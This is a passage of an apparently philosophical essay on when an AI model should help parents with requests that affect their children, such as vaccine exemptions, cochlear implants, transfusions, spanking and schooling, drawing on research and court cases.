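Robert Mnookin, an American law professor, thinks the standard is indeterminate. He argued this in *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), which is about judges who decide where a child will live after a divorce. A rational judge would list the possible outcomes of each arrangement, estimate how likely each outcome was, and decide how good or bad it would be for the child. The judge would then multiply each outcome's probability by its value and add up the results to find the value of the arrangement. Mnookin argued that judges usually have neither the probabilities nor an agreed source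 for the values.

Both gaps appear in ordinary questions. Suppose a father asks whether his shy five-year-old should start school in September or wait a year. Starting now carries a 40% chance of an unhappy first year and waiting carries 20%, but waiting raises the chance that the boy will be bored at ten from 10% to 25%. Waiting therefore cuts the first risk by 20 points and raises the second by 15, so it is better only if an unhappy first year is more than three-quarters as bad as being bored at ten. Research on school starting ages can't settle that comparison, and nobody has figures like these for this particular boy.

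Mnookin (2014) returned to his article almost forty years later, in *Child Custody Revisited*, and thought both criticisms still held. Many American states had given judges lists of factors to consider, but the lists covered nearly everything relevant to a child and left judges to decide how to weigh the factors. He worried that judges fall back on gut feeling, and that psychologists acting as experts make predictions their research can't support. An assistant could easily make the same mistake, because it can write a fluent paragraph about what a shy boy needs even if no one knows.

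However, Mnookin thought some cases were easy because people agree about what is very bad for a child, as when one home carries a substantial risk of serious harm in the near future and the other doesn't. A judge also has to choose a home, whereas an assistant can tell the father what is uncertain and leave the choice to him. Indeterminacy is therefore a much stronger objection to refusing to help him than to giving him advice.

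### Accounts of a good childhood

Until recently, few philosophers tried to fill Mnookin's second gap. Aristotle thought a boy could not be happy, because he was not yet capable of virtuous activity. Anthony Skelton, in *Children and Well-Being*, replies that children may do well in a different way from adults. He compares several recent accounts, including Samantha Brennan's list of goods, Brighouse and Swift's list of interests, and Richard Kraut's theory that children do well when they enjoy developing their powers. These accounts lead to somewhat different conclusions about the summer of maths.

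| Account | What makes a child's life go well | The summer of maths |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | Bad if he hates it, good if he loves it |
| Brennan | Imaginative play, relationships, time outdoors, affection, sport, music and art, health, and some other goods | Bad, because it leaves little time for most of these |
| Brighouse and Swift | Meeting physical, cognitive, emotional and moral interests, and enjoying childhood | Good for him cognitively, but probably bad for his enjoyment of childhood |
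| Kraut | Pleasure in developing physical, cognitive, emotional, sensory and social powers | Good as far as he enjoys it, but it develops only one kind of power |
| Skelton | Happiness in intellectual activity, valuable relationships and play | Good only if the maths makes him happy, and even then short of play and friends |

The accounts disagree most about whether something can be good for a child without making the child happy. On Brennan's list, playing outdoors can be good for a boy who would rather be indoors. Skelton has argued for a hybrid theory, on which the boy must also be happy doing it. This implies that a stimulating relationship with a teacher does not benefit a boy who takes no happiness in it, which is hard to believe. Skelton concedes that plain lists may turn out to be the best theories for children. If they are, an assistant should give a child's complaints less weight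 than it should if the hybrid theory is right.

Skelton (2015), in *Tiny happy people faring well*, also expects the right account of a child's good to change as the child grows, perhaps significantly. What is good for a toddler may be a poor guide to what is good for a twelve-year-old.

Some goods may matter in childhood whether or not they prepare the child for anything. Colin Macleod calls these the *intrinsic goods of childhood*, and the examples Clayton discusses include carefree and imaginative play, aesthetic experience, and fun. Brighouse and Swift add sexual innocence. Sarah Hannan, whose argument Skelton reports, objects that innocence can leave a child open to exploitation, and that a child who is carefree about schoolwork may be worse off later. These are good reasons to tell children what they need to know, but they don't show that being carefree is worthless when a child is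 safe.

Gheaus doubts that any of the usual examples are good only for children. Adults benefit from unstructured play too, but they find it harder to lose themselves in it, and play also helps children develop. So adults can't fully make up for a childhood without it, and the father could not make up for his son's lost summer by giving him a long holiday when he is thirty.

Gheaus also gives the example of heavy economic responsibilities that make a person's childhood worse but their adulthood better. Someone who valued childhood only as preparation would have little reason to object. In *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (2015), she argues that childhood has value of its own, partly because children can experiment before they settle into a stable self. If she is right, an assistant has to weigh the interests of the nine-year-old against those of the man he will become, and the father's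 hopes for the scholarship don't determine how much each should count.

### Three ways to avoid a contested account

One reply to the third step of the argument is that parents who disagree about what makes a good childhood may still agree on enough to protect a child, so an assistant could rely on a short list of goods that nearly every view accepts. Skelton thinks theories of a child's good overlap much in practice, since even hedonists would recommend friends, play and learning. Mnookin's easy cases rely on a similar consensus about what is very bad for a child.

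Fowler (2021), in *The Implications of Perfectionism*, objects that a list general enough for everyone to accept gives us little basis for criticizing anything. His example is sexual intimacy, which most people think can be valuable, although they disagree about which relationships make it so. The same problem arises with children. Everyone agrees that an eleven-year-old needs good relationships with adults, but if her parents want her to spend every weekend with a religious teacher whom she admires and is slightly afraid of, the list doesn't settle whether that relationship is good.

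A list also doesn't settle how much each good is worth. The father may agree that play is good for his son and still think the scholarship matters more. So the short list is enough to reject the third step when a child would go almost entirely without something on it, but it helps much less when parents trade one good for another.

A different reply is to protect only goods that are useful in any later life. Rawls listed such goods for adults, including basic liberties, opportunities and income, because people need these whatever they want to do. Clayton adapts the idea to children. He would judge an upbringing by whether it gives the child a sense of justice and the rational, intellectual and physical capacities to choose and pursue goals, without asking how well the child's life is going.

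This works well for literacy and health, but it gives no guidance about a seven-year-old with an incurable illness who will probably not live to ten. Her parents ask for a plan with four hours of lessons a day to keep her level with her class. The plan may be good for her if she loves lessons, but it is bad for her if they exhaust her and she wants to see her friends. That harm is to her present life, so to explain it an assistant has to say something about what is good for a child now.

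The third reply is that an assistant could use the law's list of harms instead of judging the child's good itself. *Parental Rights vs. Best Interests of the Child* (1995) quotes Mnookin's view that courts protecting children enforce "minimum social standards" and don't try to do what is best. An assistant could adopt those minimums and help with everything above them. Citizens can argue about the law in public and change it, which they can't easily do with a company's opinions about childhood.

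But the legislators who wrote those standards had to take a view of what is good for children, so the protection isn't neutral. The assistant does avoid having to form that view itself, which has some value, just as there is value in a pharmacist following public rules about doses instead of private hunches. Still, child-protection law mainly sets out when officials should act against a parent's wishes, and it would probably allow the summer of maths. And if a legislature repealed its law against neglect, neglected children would be no better off. An assistant should still care about neglect then, because the law's purpose was to protect those children.

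### A deaf infant and a cochlear implant

Two couples each have an eight-month-old deaf daughter. The first couple can hear and want a letter asking a hospital to assess their daughter for a cochlear implant. The second couple are Deaf, a word many people capitalize when it refers to members of a community with its own sign language and culture. They want a letter declining the same assessment, and they will raise their daughter in sign language.

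A surgeon places a cochlear implant's electrodes in the inner ear, and an external processor turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. The implant doesn't give ordinary hearing, and results vary. Children who get one early generally learn to speak more easily than those who get one later, so if the parents wait until their daughter is old enough to choose, they will already have made much of the decision for her.

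The hearing couple may think that going without an implant would obviously harm a deaf child, because she would miss most of the benefits other people get from hearing. The Deaf couple may think their daughter lacks nothing she needs, because she will have a full language from infancy, parents who use it fluently, and a community that shares it. They could add that surgery carries some risk, that speech training would take many hours of her childhood, and that she might grow up thinking of herself as someone who needed repair.

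A list of widely accepted goods would include communication, but the couples disagree about whether that has to include speech. Judging by what is useful in any later life seems to favour the implant, since spoken language opens up more jobs and the girl could stop wearing the processor at eighteen. The Deaf couple can reply that fluent signing is also useful to a deaf adult, but this better supports teaching her to sign than refusing the implant, because she could have both. Where the law leaves the decision to parents, the assistant may legally write either letter, but that doesn't show whether either girl would be worse off.

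An assistant that had to judge might well favour an implant and sign language for both girls. That judgment is defensible, but it depends on how much hearing would add to the life of someone who already has a language and a community without it, and the couples disagree about that.

Both couples should agree that a baby needs a language she can understand, and needs it early. This matters most for the hearing couple, who may not have thought of learning to sign. Their daughter may wait months for surgery, and the implant may work less well than they hope. The assistant should write their letter and suggest that they start signing with her now. It should also write the Deaf couple's letter, after telling them that an implant is likely to help less with speech if they change their minds later.

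### One developer's view of childhood

Suppose instead that the developer decided deaf infants should have implants, and that its assistant declined to write parents' letters refusing the surgery. Families can usually get a second opinion on a doctor's advice, but the assistant would pressure every Deaf couple who used it. Many people who sign from birth are children of Deaf parents, so one company's opinion about hearing could eventually change who belongs to a small language community. This is the most serious objection to letting an assistant act on judgments about children's good.

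Even a mild judgment can have a large effect. If 200,000 parents a year asked whether to delay school, and a slight preference for delay changed one decision in twenty, 10,000 children would start a year later because of how a company had trained its model. One of Mnookin's complaints about judges is that they may decide similar cases differently. An assistant could avoid this, but if its judgment is wrong, it will repeat the same mistake in all of those cases.

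Fowler's answer to the argument from disagreement doesn't help much here. If people tend to adopt the beliefs of their community, so do the people who work for AI companies, and they have no special claim to a better view of childhood than parents have. Ebels-Duggan, a philosopher who defends a liberal state that gives parents considerable freedom, argues that no single approach to education can be justified to all reasonable citizens. A company that can't justify its approach to everyone should be even more hesitant than a state, because parents can't vote it out.

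Defenders of the best-interests view can reply that complying without comment also affects children on a large scale. If an assistant writes every hearing couple's letter and never mentions sign language, many deaf infants may go longer than necessary without a language they can follow. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child counts failures to act as actions that concern children, so under that standard a developer couldn't avoid responsibility by saying its assistant only did what the parents asked.

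The reply is right that silence isn't harmless. But the effects of compliance vary because parents want different things, whereas an assistant that acts on its own view pushes many families in one direction. This difference shrinks when parents tend to make the same mistake, as hearing parents of deaf children may if they have never met a Deaf adult. Compliance then pushes families in one direction too, and the assistant has a strong reason to speak up.

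The assistant can do that without refusing. The hearing couple can ignore information about signing, so a mistake in the developer's view would do less damage than a policy of refusing to help with letters. The developer could also publish the judgments it builds into its assistant. The UN Committee asks states to explain the criteria they used to decide what was best for a child and how they weighed the child's interests against other considerations. If a developer did the same, Deaf organisations could challenge its view of implants before that view reached any families.

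The father who wants eight hours of maths a day is asking for a summer with almost no play or friends, which would be bad for a child on nearly every account of a good childhood. The assistant should tell him so, decline to draw up that timetable, and offer a shorter one. If he then asks for three hours each morning, the assistant should write the timetable even if it would have chosen two hours.

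## Medicine and discipline: what evidence of harm settles

The father who wants his son to do eight hours of maths a day might agree with the assistant about every fact and still want the timetable. Other requests are based on a factual mistake. A mother who thinks measles is no worse than a cold wants her son to stay well, as his paediatrician does, so accurate information might end their disagreement without anyone discussing what makes a childhood good. If most requests were like hers, an assistant could protect children mainly by getting its facts right. Medicine and discipline are good areas in which to test this idea because researchers have studied both for decades.

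### What the measles figures settle

Suppose the mother who wants the exemption letter lives in the United States. Every state requires vaccines for school, and most allow religious or philosophical exemptions, according to *National Kindergarten Vaccination Coverage Rate Data Continues to Show Declines in Protection*, by the advocacy group Vaccinate Your Family.

She is asking in a bad year for measles. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the official count as 6,943 confirmed cases by 3 December, three times the total for 2025 and the most since 1991. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, lists 12 deaths. Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) reports that state health departments count at least 15. The Straits Times' *US CDC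 reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to the CDC's decision to use national mortality statistics instead of the states' own figures.

Exemptions are also rising. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2026, reports that 4.2% of kindergartners, or about 155,000 children, had exemptions in the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6% a year earlier. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) attributes the whole increase to religious and personal exemptions, because medical exemptions have not risen since 2019–20.

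Evidence of harm settles some disagreements. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2025) describes a 2025 poll in which almost a fifth of American adults thought it probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles. That claim is false. Measles kills around one in 1,000 people who catch it, and two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97% of infections. If the mother believes the claim, the assistant should tell her it is wrong, which doesn't require a theory of childhood.

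The figures show less clearly whether the letter would put her son at significant risk of serious harm. About 280,000 kindergartners have no record of full measles vaccination, so perhaps five million Americans under twenty lack one. About 4,000 people of that age have had confirmed measles this year. On this crude estimate, an unvaccinated child's chance of catching measles in 2026 was a little under one in a thousand, and of dying from it around one in a million.

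But an average is misleading because measles spreads in clusters. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports that 95% of this year's cases were part of outbreaks, and that one patient can infect nine in ten of the unprotected people nearby. If another child at the boy's nursery has measles, he will probably catch it, and about one in six patients under five has been hospitalized. So the same letter could pose a tiny risk in one town and a serious one in the next. The assistant would have to ask where he lives and consider that an exemption may last for years while local vaccination rates fall.

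The boy can also infect other people. Babies usually get their first dose at 12 to 15 months, so younger ones depend mostly on the immunity of the people around them. An assistant can consider that risk without judging what is good for the boy, and his mother's authority doesn't extend to other people's children. This is probably the most neutral reason to hesitate over the letter, although it protects those children rather than her son.

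Michaud reports that in January 2026 Ralph Abraham, then the CDC's deputy director, spoke of communities that "choose to be unvaccinated" and described this as "their personal freedom". More than half of this year's measles patients were under twenty, and most of the younger ones will not have made that choice themselves. Abraham's remark treats power over a child as part of a parent's own liberty, a mistake Mill complained of and one that measles figures cannot correct.

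### Prayer in place of treatment

When parents refuse medical care altogether, the facts are much more one-sided. Seth Asser, a paediatrician, and Rita Swan studied such refusals in *Child Fatalities From Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect* (1998). Swan had been a Christian Scientist, and her baby son died of meningitis in 1977 after she and her husband relied on prayer. She later founded an organisation that campaigned against religious exemptions from child-neglect laws.

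Asser and Swan looked for American children who had died between 1975 and 1995 after their parents withheld treatment on religious grounds. They found 172 deaths with good enough records to establish the cause, and estimated each child's chance of survival with ordinary care. That chance was more than 90% for 140 of the children and more than half for another 18. All but three of the remaining 14 would probably have benefited to some extent from care.

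The study's cases came from news reports, court records and the files of Swan's organisation, among other places, so they can't show how often faith healing kills. The study also includes no children who recovered without treatment. Neither limit affects the main finding, because doctors already knew how many children survive appendicitis or diabetes with treatment.

Many of these parents were trying hard to save their children. In one case, a two-year-old choked on a piece of banana, and her parents spent most of an hour phoning members of their religious circle to ask for prayers while she still showed signs of life. They presumably expected prayer to work, which is a prediction about this world, and the evidence is against it. If they had messaged an assistant, it should have told them to call an ambulance and explained how to clear her airway, and they could have prayed as well.

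Other parents act on a belief about their duty, sometimes along with a prediction about what will help their child. Kara Neumann, an eleven-year-old in Wisconsin, died in 2008 of untreated diabetes while her family prayed around her. Her father testified that going to a doctor would have meant putting the doctor before God. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld both parents' homicide convictions in 2013. Statistics about insulin would have given him good reason to doubt his hope that she would recover, but they had no bearing on his belief about what God required of him.

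### Blood transfusions and salvation

Jehovah's Witnesses make the difference clearer, because most of them accept nearly all modern medicine. They refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible's instruction to abstain from blood forbids them. Suppose a surgeon tells Witness parents that their six-year-old daughter has a 90% chance of surviving with a transfusion and a 20% chance without one. They may believe both numbers, and they want her to live. But they think a transfusion could deprive her of eternal life, and a clinical trial can't test that belief.

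When a young child's life depends on a blood transfusion, courts almost always order it over the parents' religious objections. In 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that let judges in Washington State do so, citing its decision in Prince v. Massachusetts. English and Canadian courts take the same approach with young children. Judges can order the transfusion without deciding whether the parents' religion is false, because they consider the child's health and not the afterlife.

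Cases are harder when teenagers share their parents' belief. In an English case from 1990, *Re E*, a fifteen-year-old boy with leukaemia refused transfusions, but a judge authorised them. When he turned eighteen he refused again, and he died. In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a fourteen-year-old girl with Crohn's disease who was bleeding internally. Psychiatrists had found that she understood her condition and what might happen if she refused treatment. The court upheld the order to treat her, but the majority held that judges must give a young person's views more weight as the young person matures. The Supreme Court of Illinois had gone further in 1989, in *In re E.G.*, holding that a minor who is mature enough may refuse treatment. The courts mostly agreed about the medical effects of transfusion but differed over how much a sincere and informed refusal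 should count at fourteen or seventeen.

The decision to give the six-year-old a transfusion did not rest on the facts alone, even though 90% is so much better than 20%. Her parents can object that the judge counted only the outcomes that doctors can observe. If the parents are right about salvation, the judge has done their daughter the greatest harm possible.

A court could hardly do anything else, however. If the loss of eternal life counted at all, it would outweigh any number of years on earth, and the court would have to do whatever the most demanding religion required. Different religions would also require opposite things. So judges have to leave out claims about eternal life, which is fair in one sense, because they would also ignore such claims from a church that insisted on transfusions. But judges chose the rule that only this life counts, without a medical study to establish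 it, and Witness parents have a real complaint that it works against them.

The best defence of the rule is that it keeps a six-year-old girl alive to decide for herself later whether to become a Witness and refuse blood. This is Feinberg's argument, and it is much stronger here than it was for gymnastics. It requires assuming that her chance to decide matters more than a spiritual danger only her parents can see, but not that their faith is false.

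An assistant can do a lot to help these parents before anyone goes to court. If the girl is waiting for heart surgery, it can explain how doctors treat anaemia beforehand and how some hospitals collect a patient's own blood during an operation and return it, which some Witnesses accept. It can draft a letter asking the surgeon to try these methods first. It should not draft an instruction to withhold blood even if she is dying, and it should tell the parents that the hospital would probably ask a judge for permission to give it. Some parents may find a judge's decision easier to accept than giving consent themselves.

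### Getting the facts wrong and giving way to parents

Everything so far assumes that the assistant knows the facts. It doesn't always, and many people rely on it. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

Tiller and colleagues ran one of the harsher tests, which BMJ Group summarised in April 2026 in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary reader towards useless treatment or harm. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and a fifth were highly problematic. The chatbots did better on vaccines, but 22% of those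 answers were still problematic, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they ran the test in February 2025, so the results are a poor guide to assistants at the end of 2026. Newer models have done better on narrower subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. The eight flawed answers all came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

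False premises are more worrying for parents, who often already have a theory when they ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study published in the *Lancet* that January in which researchers gave chatbots fabricated medical claims. The best chatbot accepted more than 10% of them and the worst more than half, though companies have since updated many of the models. A father who writes that his daughter's fever is "just the vaccine leaving her body" needs an assistant that doesn't base its answer on that claim.

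All of these tests measure accuracy, not how far a chatbot gives way to a parent, which is a separate fault. An assistant could describe measles perfectly and still write the mother an excellent letter. Training on better medical sources wouldn't change that, though it would help an assistant that exaggerated the risk tenfold and refused to write the letter.

A tester could check for deference to parents by asking an assistant for two letters with the same medical facts, one declining a tetanus injection for the user and the other declining it for the user's four-year-old. If the assistant describes tetanus correctly both times and writes both letters equally readily, it is treating the child as part of the parent, and more medical knowledge will not change that.

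The two faults can also reinforce each other. Tiller and colleagues criticized chatbots for false balance, or presenting scientific and unscientific claims as though the evidence supported them equally. An assistant that wants to respect every family's beliefs may do this. It can respect a mother's beliefs by staying neutral on whether God forbids a vaccine, while still telling her clearly what the evidence shows about whether the vaccine causes autism.

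A developer also cannot avoid the problem by having its assistant repeat whatever the government says. The White House launched a chatbot called America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Gounder, a doctor, asked it 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects for a CBS News report, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. It got some right and some wrong. A month earlier, Seitz and Armour (2026) had reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the administration was carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines. President Trump publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, but Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link.

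An assistant that relies on officials for its facts may repeat their mistakes. Public authorities may have a fair claim to decide which risks parents can take, but being elected does not make them right about factual questions such as what causes autism.

### What the spanking studies found

Spanking looks like a better subject for evidence than salvation. Most parents who spank want the child to behave, and researchers can measure behaviour.

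Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor (2016), in *Spanking and Child Outcomes*, combined 75 studies covering about 161,000 children. They counted only open-handed hitting on the bottom or limbs, because critics had complained that earlier reviews mixed spanking with beatings. They examined 17 outcomes, such as aggression, mental health problems and poor relationships with parents. Spanking was associated with worse results on 13 of them and better results on none.

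The average effect size was 0.33, so the two groups' average scores differed by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If 100 children whose parents don't spank them lined up from the fewest problems to the most, the average spanked child would stand near 63rd place, compared with about 50th for the average child who isn't spanked.

The two groups still overlap a great deal. If someone picked one child at random from each, the spanked child would have more problems about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The difference is easier to see among children with the most severe problems. If 10% of children who aren't spanked score above a worrying level, about 17% of spanked children would, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

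In *Physical punishment and lifelong outcomes in low- and middle-income countries*, Jorge Cuartas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 195 studies from 92 countries to see whether physical punishment is also linked to harm where it is more common. Some researchers had suggested that children mind it less when it seems normal. The review found that physical punishment was linked to worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes, including mental health, schoolwork and later violence. It found no link with the other three, which were motor skills, general cognitive skills and child labour. These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that physical punishment is harmless where it is customary.

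The World Health Organization's 2025 report, *Corporal punishment of children*, estimates that 1.2 billion children experience physical punishment at home each year. In an analysis of 49 poorer countries, children who had experienced it were 24% less likely to be developing as expected for their age. Both this report and the one by Cuartas and colleagues cover more than open-handed spanking, including children hit with objects or on the head. Their results therefore apply less directly to the six-year-old whose parents want a plan for mild spanking than Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor's do.

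### Larzelere's objection

Robert Larzelere, a psychologist at Oklahoma State University, thinks most of this research confuses cause and effect. Parents spank children who misbehave, so a boy who hits his sister every day will get spanked more than a boy who seldom hits anyone. He will probably still be the more aggressive of the two next year, whatever his parents do. Similarly, patients in hospital are sicker than people at home, but that doesn't show that hospitals make people ill.

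Researchers try to correct for this by comparing children who behaved equally badly at the start. Larzelere replies that they measure early behaviour imperfectly, so some of the original difference remains. To test this, he, Ronald Cox and Gail Smith applied the same statistical method to grounding children, taking away privileges and sending them to psychotherapy in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?* (2010). These responses also appeared to make children worse. Either all of them are harmful, or the method makes nearly any response to a difficult child look harmful.

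In *Improving Causal Inferences in Meta-Analyses of Longitudinal Studies* (2018), Larzelere, Marjorie Gunnoe and Christopher Ferguson then pooled studies that had followed children over time. Spanking carried a small risk of later aggression and similar problems under one standard way of adjusting for earlier behaviour, but had a small benefit under another.

Gershoff has tried to answer the objection with closer comparisons. She studied about 12,000 American children with Kierra Sattler and Arya Ansari in *Strengthening Causal Estimates for Links Between Spanking and Children's Externalizing Behavior Problems* (2018). They matched five-year-olds who had been spanked with similar children who had not, based on earlier behaviour and many facts about their families. The spanked children had more behaviour problems at six and at eight. But matching can only account for what was measured, and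 parents may respond to something in a child that no questionnaire records.

Frequent spanking seems likely to do some lasting harm, because the studies are so consistent, though no one will confirm this by randomly assigning thousands of children to years of spanking. How much harm mild, occasional spanking does is uncertain, and an assistant that told parents the amount was known would be making the kind of factual error that Tiller and colleagues looked for.

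But Larzelere's position gives the parents of the six-year-old less support than they might expect. In *Comparing Child Outcomes of Physical Punishment and Alternative Disciplinary Tactics* (2005), he and Brett Kuhn found that spanking compared well with most alternatives only when a parent who was in control used it as a backup, after a child between two and six had defied a milder measure such as a time-out. It compared badly when parents used it severely or as their main method, which is roughly what a "plan for spanking" suggests.

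*Adjusting Chair Timeout Enforcement Procedures for Oppositional Children* (Mark Roberts and Scott Powers, 1990) compared ways of getting defiant young children to stay in a time-out chair. A spank worked, but so did briefly confining the child to a room behind a barrier. So even someone who accepts most of Larzelere's criticism can ask why parents should hurt a child when something else would work as well.

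### Where spanking is lawful

Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, and about 70 countries now prohibit all corporal punishment, including at home. Every American state still lets parents use reasonable physical force. If the assistant follows local law, it will refuse to write the plan for a couple in Stockholm but write it for a couple in Dallas.

The law should make some difference to the assistant's answer. A parent in Stockholm needs to know that spanking is illegal there and that social services may get involved. But a slap feels much the same to a six-year-old in Stockholm as in Dallas, and the research is the same too. If the assistant declines to help in Stockholm because spanking is bad for children, it has the same reason to decline in Dallas.

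An AI assistant that declines to write a spanking plan doesn't reverse the Texas legislature's decision to leave spanking to parents, few of whom need a written plan to spank. Declining is therefore consistent with an argument that a defender of the parents could make, that an AI company shouldn't reverse what an elected legislature has weighed and decided.

The assistant should still answer the Dallas couple's questions about what Texas law allows and what the research found, including that experts disagree about mild spanking. If they say they have already been spanking him and feel bad about it, a lecture would be useless and perhaps unkind. Writing a spanking plan is different because the assistant would have to specify which misbehaviour to punish with blows, and how many to give.

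### The letter and the plan under the four views

The same evidence leads to different answers depending on which view the assistant follows.

| View | Vaccine exemption letter | Spanking plan |
|---|---|---|
| The parent speaks for the child | Explain the risk of measles, then write it | Mention the alternatives, then write it |
| Harm threshold | Write it where measles is rare, and decline during an outbreak nearby | Write it if the spanking is mild and occasional, and decline if the child might get hurt badly or often |
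| Open future | Probably decline, because measles can cause lasting disability and the vaccine closes off almost nothing | Probably write it, unless fear or injury would limit the child later |
| Best interests | Decline, and help the mother arrange the vaccine | Decline, and offer a plan without hitting |

Clayton would also ask about the parents' reasons. The mother is exposing her son to a disease for the sake of a religion he may not keep, and he could resent that even if he never falls ill. Parents who spank only to stop their child from running into the road have a reason the child could accept as an adult. Parents who spank because scripture tells them to are like the mother, because their child may not keep their religion and could resent being spanked for it.

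New evidence would change some of these answers and not others. If measles disappeared again, an assistant using the harm threshold could help with the letter almost everywhere. If a convincing study showed that mild spanking causes serious depression, the same assistant could not help with the plan. An assistant that lets the parent speak for the child would give the same help in every case and only change its advice. The facts matter a great deal, but how they affect the assistant's answer depends on the standard it has already chosen.

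The threshold seems about right for the letter, as long as the assistant also gives some weight to the risk to other children. If measles is spreading near the boy, the assistant should decline to write the letter and tell his mother how quickly he could get a first or second dose. If it isn't, the risk to him this year is small and the law leaves the choice to her. The assistant should then explain the risks to him and to others, and help her state her own belief truthfully on whatever form her state uses. It should not invent religious arguments for her, because a service that did so for anyone who asked could add many children to the 155,000.

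The threshold gives a worse answer about spanking. Mild spanking may never cause serious harm, but it is meant to hurt, and the parents could get what they want without it. An injection hurts too, but nothing else protects a child as well from measles. The assistant should decline to write the spanking plan and offer a different one for their son: one clear instruction, one warning, a few minutes in a chair, and a short stay in his room if he won't sit there. This may well satisfy parents who only want him to behave.

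Some parents believe that God commands them to use the rod, and they could accept every number in Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor's review and still feel bound to spank their six-year-old. The assistant should decline to help with their plan too, but here it relies less on the research than on the judgment that a six-year-old's pain must be justified by what it does for him. Most parents, including many who spank, would agree with that judgment, but these parents don't, and evidence about the effects of spanking can't show that they are wrong.

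## Schooling and religion: whether teaching can harm a child

Unlike a spanking, which hurts whatever the parents intend, a lesson about the six days of creation may be something a child enjoys, so anyone who thinks it harms her has to say what she loses. She might lose true beliefs or future choices, but people who disagree about how to live also disagree about how much those are worth. American judges have argued about this for decades, usually in cases where parents objected to what a school would teach.

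### Two more years of school for Amish teenagers

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three teenagers in Green County, Wisconsin, where children had to attend school until age sixteen. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. All three had left school after the eighth grade, and a court fined each of their fathers five dollars.

The families were Amish and did not object to elementary school, because they wanted their children to be able to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. But they believed high school taught competition and worldly success at the age when teenagers should be learning to live as Amish adults. They also believed that sending their children there would endanger the parents' salvation as well as the children's. They asked for an exemption from the last one or two years of required schooling.

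The Court granted it. Chief Justice Burger accepted that a state may require schooling so that children grow up able to support themselves and take part in public life. But Amish teenagers were learning to farm and keep house from their parents, and their community had a long record of supporting itself and obeying the law, so he thought another year or two of school would add little. He also thought that requiring it posed a real threat to a religious community whose faith and daily life were inseparable. Burger would not have excused parents whose objections to modern society were merely philosophical, like Thoreau's at Walden Pond.

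The Court also held that the exemption would not damage the children's health or leave them unable to earn a living or be good citizens. This resembles a harm threshold based on a short list of interests that does not include knowledge for its own sake.

The reasoning is weakest for children who leave the Amish. Wisconsin argued that they would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this speculative, because their practical skills and habits of hard work would help them find jobs. He was probably right about farm jobs, but a woman who left at twenty and wanted to be a nurse would first have to make up the high school she had missed. Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed to evidence that many children did leave.

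Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religion was her reason for not going to high school, so he agreed with the majority about her father. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views. Douglas thought an Amish child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and should have a say before the parents ruled that out. He wrote that the decision put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents." The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case and that nobody had shown their parents were keeping them home against their will. As in *Parham* seven years later, the Court was reluctant to set children against their parents.

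Douglas's complaint seems right, although hearing the children would not have solved everything. A fifteen-year-old who has grown up believing that high school is sinful, and whose father is on trial, will probably give the same answer Frieda did. But a judge who asked might at least have found a child who wanted to go to high school.

### Storybooks in Maryland

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) applied *Yoder* to children who stay in public school. Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary-school English lessons. In one, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her once he marries his boyfriend. The school board at first let parents take their children out of these lessons, but later stopped allowing this. Muslim and Christian parents sued.

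The Court ruled six to three that the parents were likely to win, and that until the case ended the schools had to warn them about the books and excuse their children. Justice Alito reasoned that the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, that the board had suggested how teachers could answer children who disagreed, and that young children tend to believe their teachers. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that exposing children to an idea does not force them to accept it, and that schools could hardly function if parents could withdraw children from any lesson that conflicted with their beliefs.

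The Court has continued in this direction. In December 2025, it told a lower court to reconsider, in light of *Mahmoud*, a challenge by Amish parents and schools to New York's refusal to allow religious exemptions from school vaccine requirements. In March 2026, in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, it sided at an early stage of the case with California parents who objected to schools not telling them when a child changed gender identity.

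These rulings limit what governments may do to parents. They don't decide whether the children would have been better off with the lessons. But if a storybook can put pressure on a six-year-old's beliefs, as Alito thought, so can a father who is his daughter's only teacher. A defender of the ruling could answer that the father, unlike the school board, has a right to influence her, but that right wouldn't mean his influence is harmless.

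### What studies of home schooling can show

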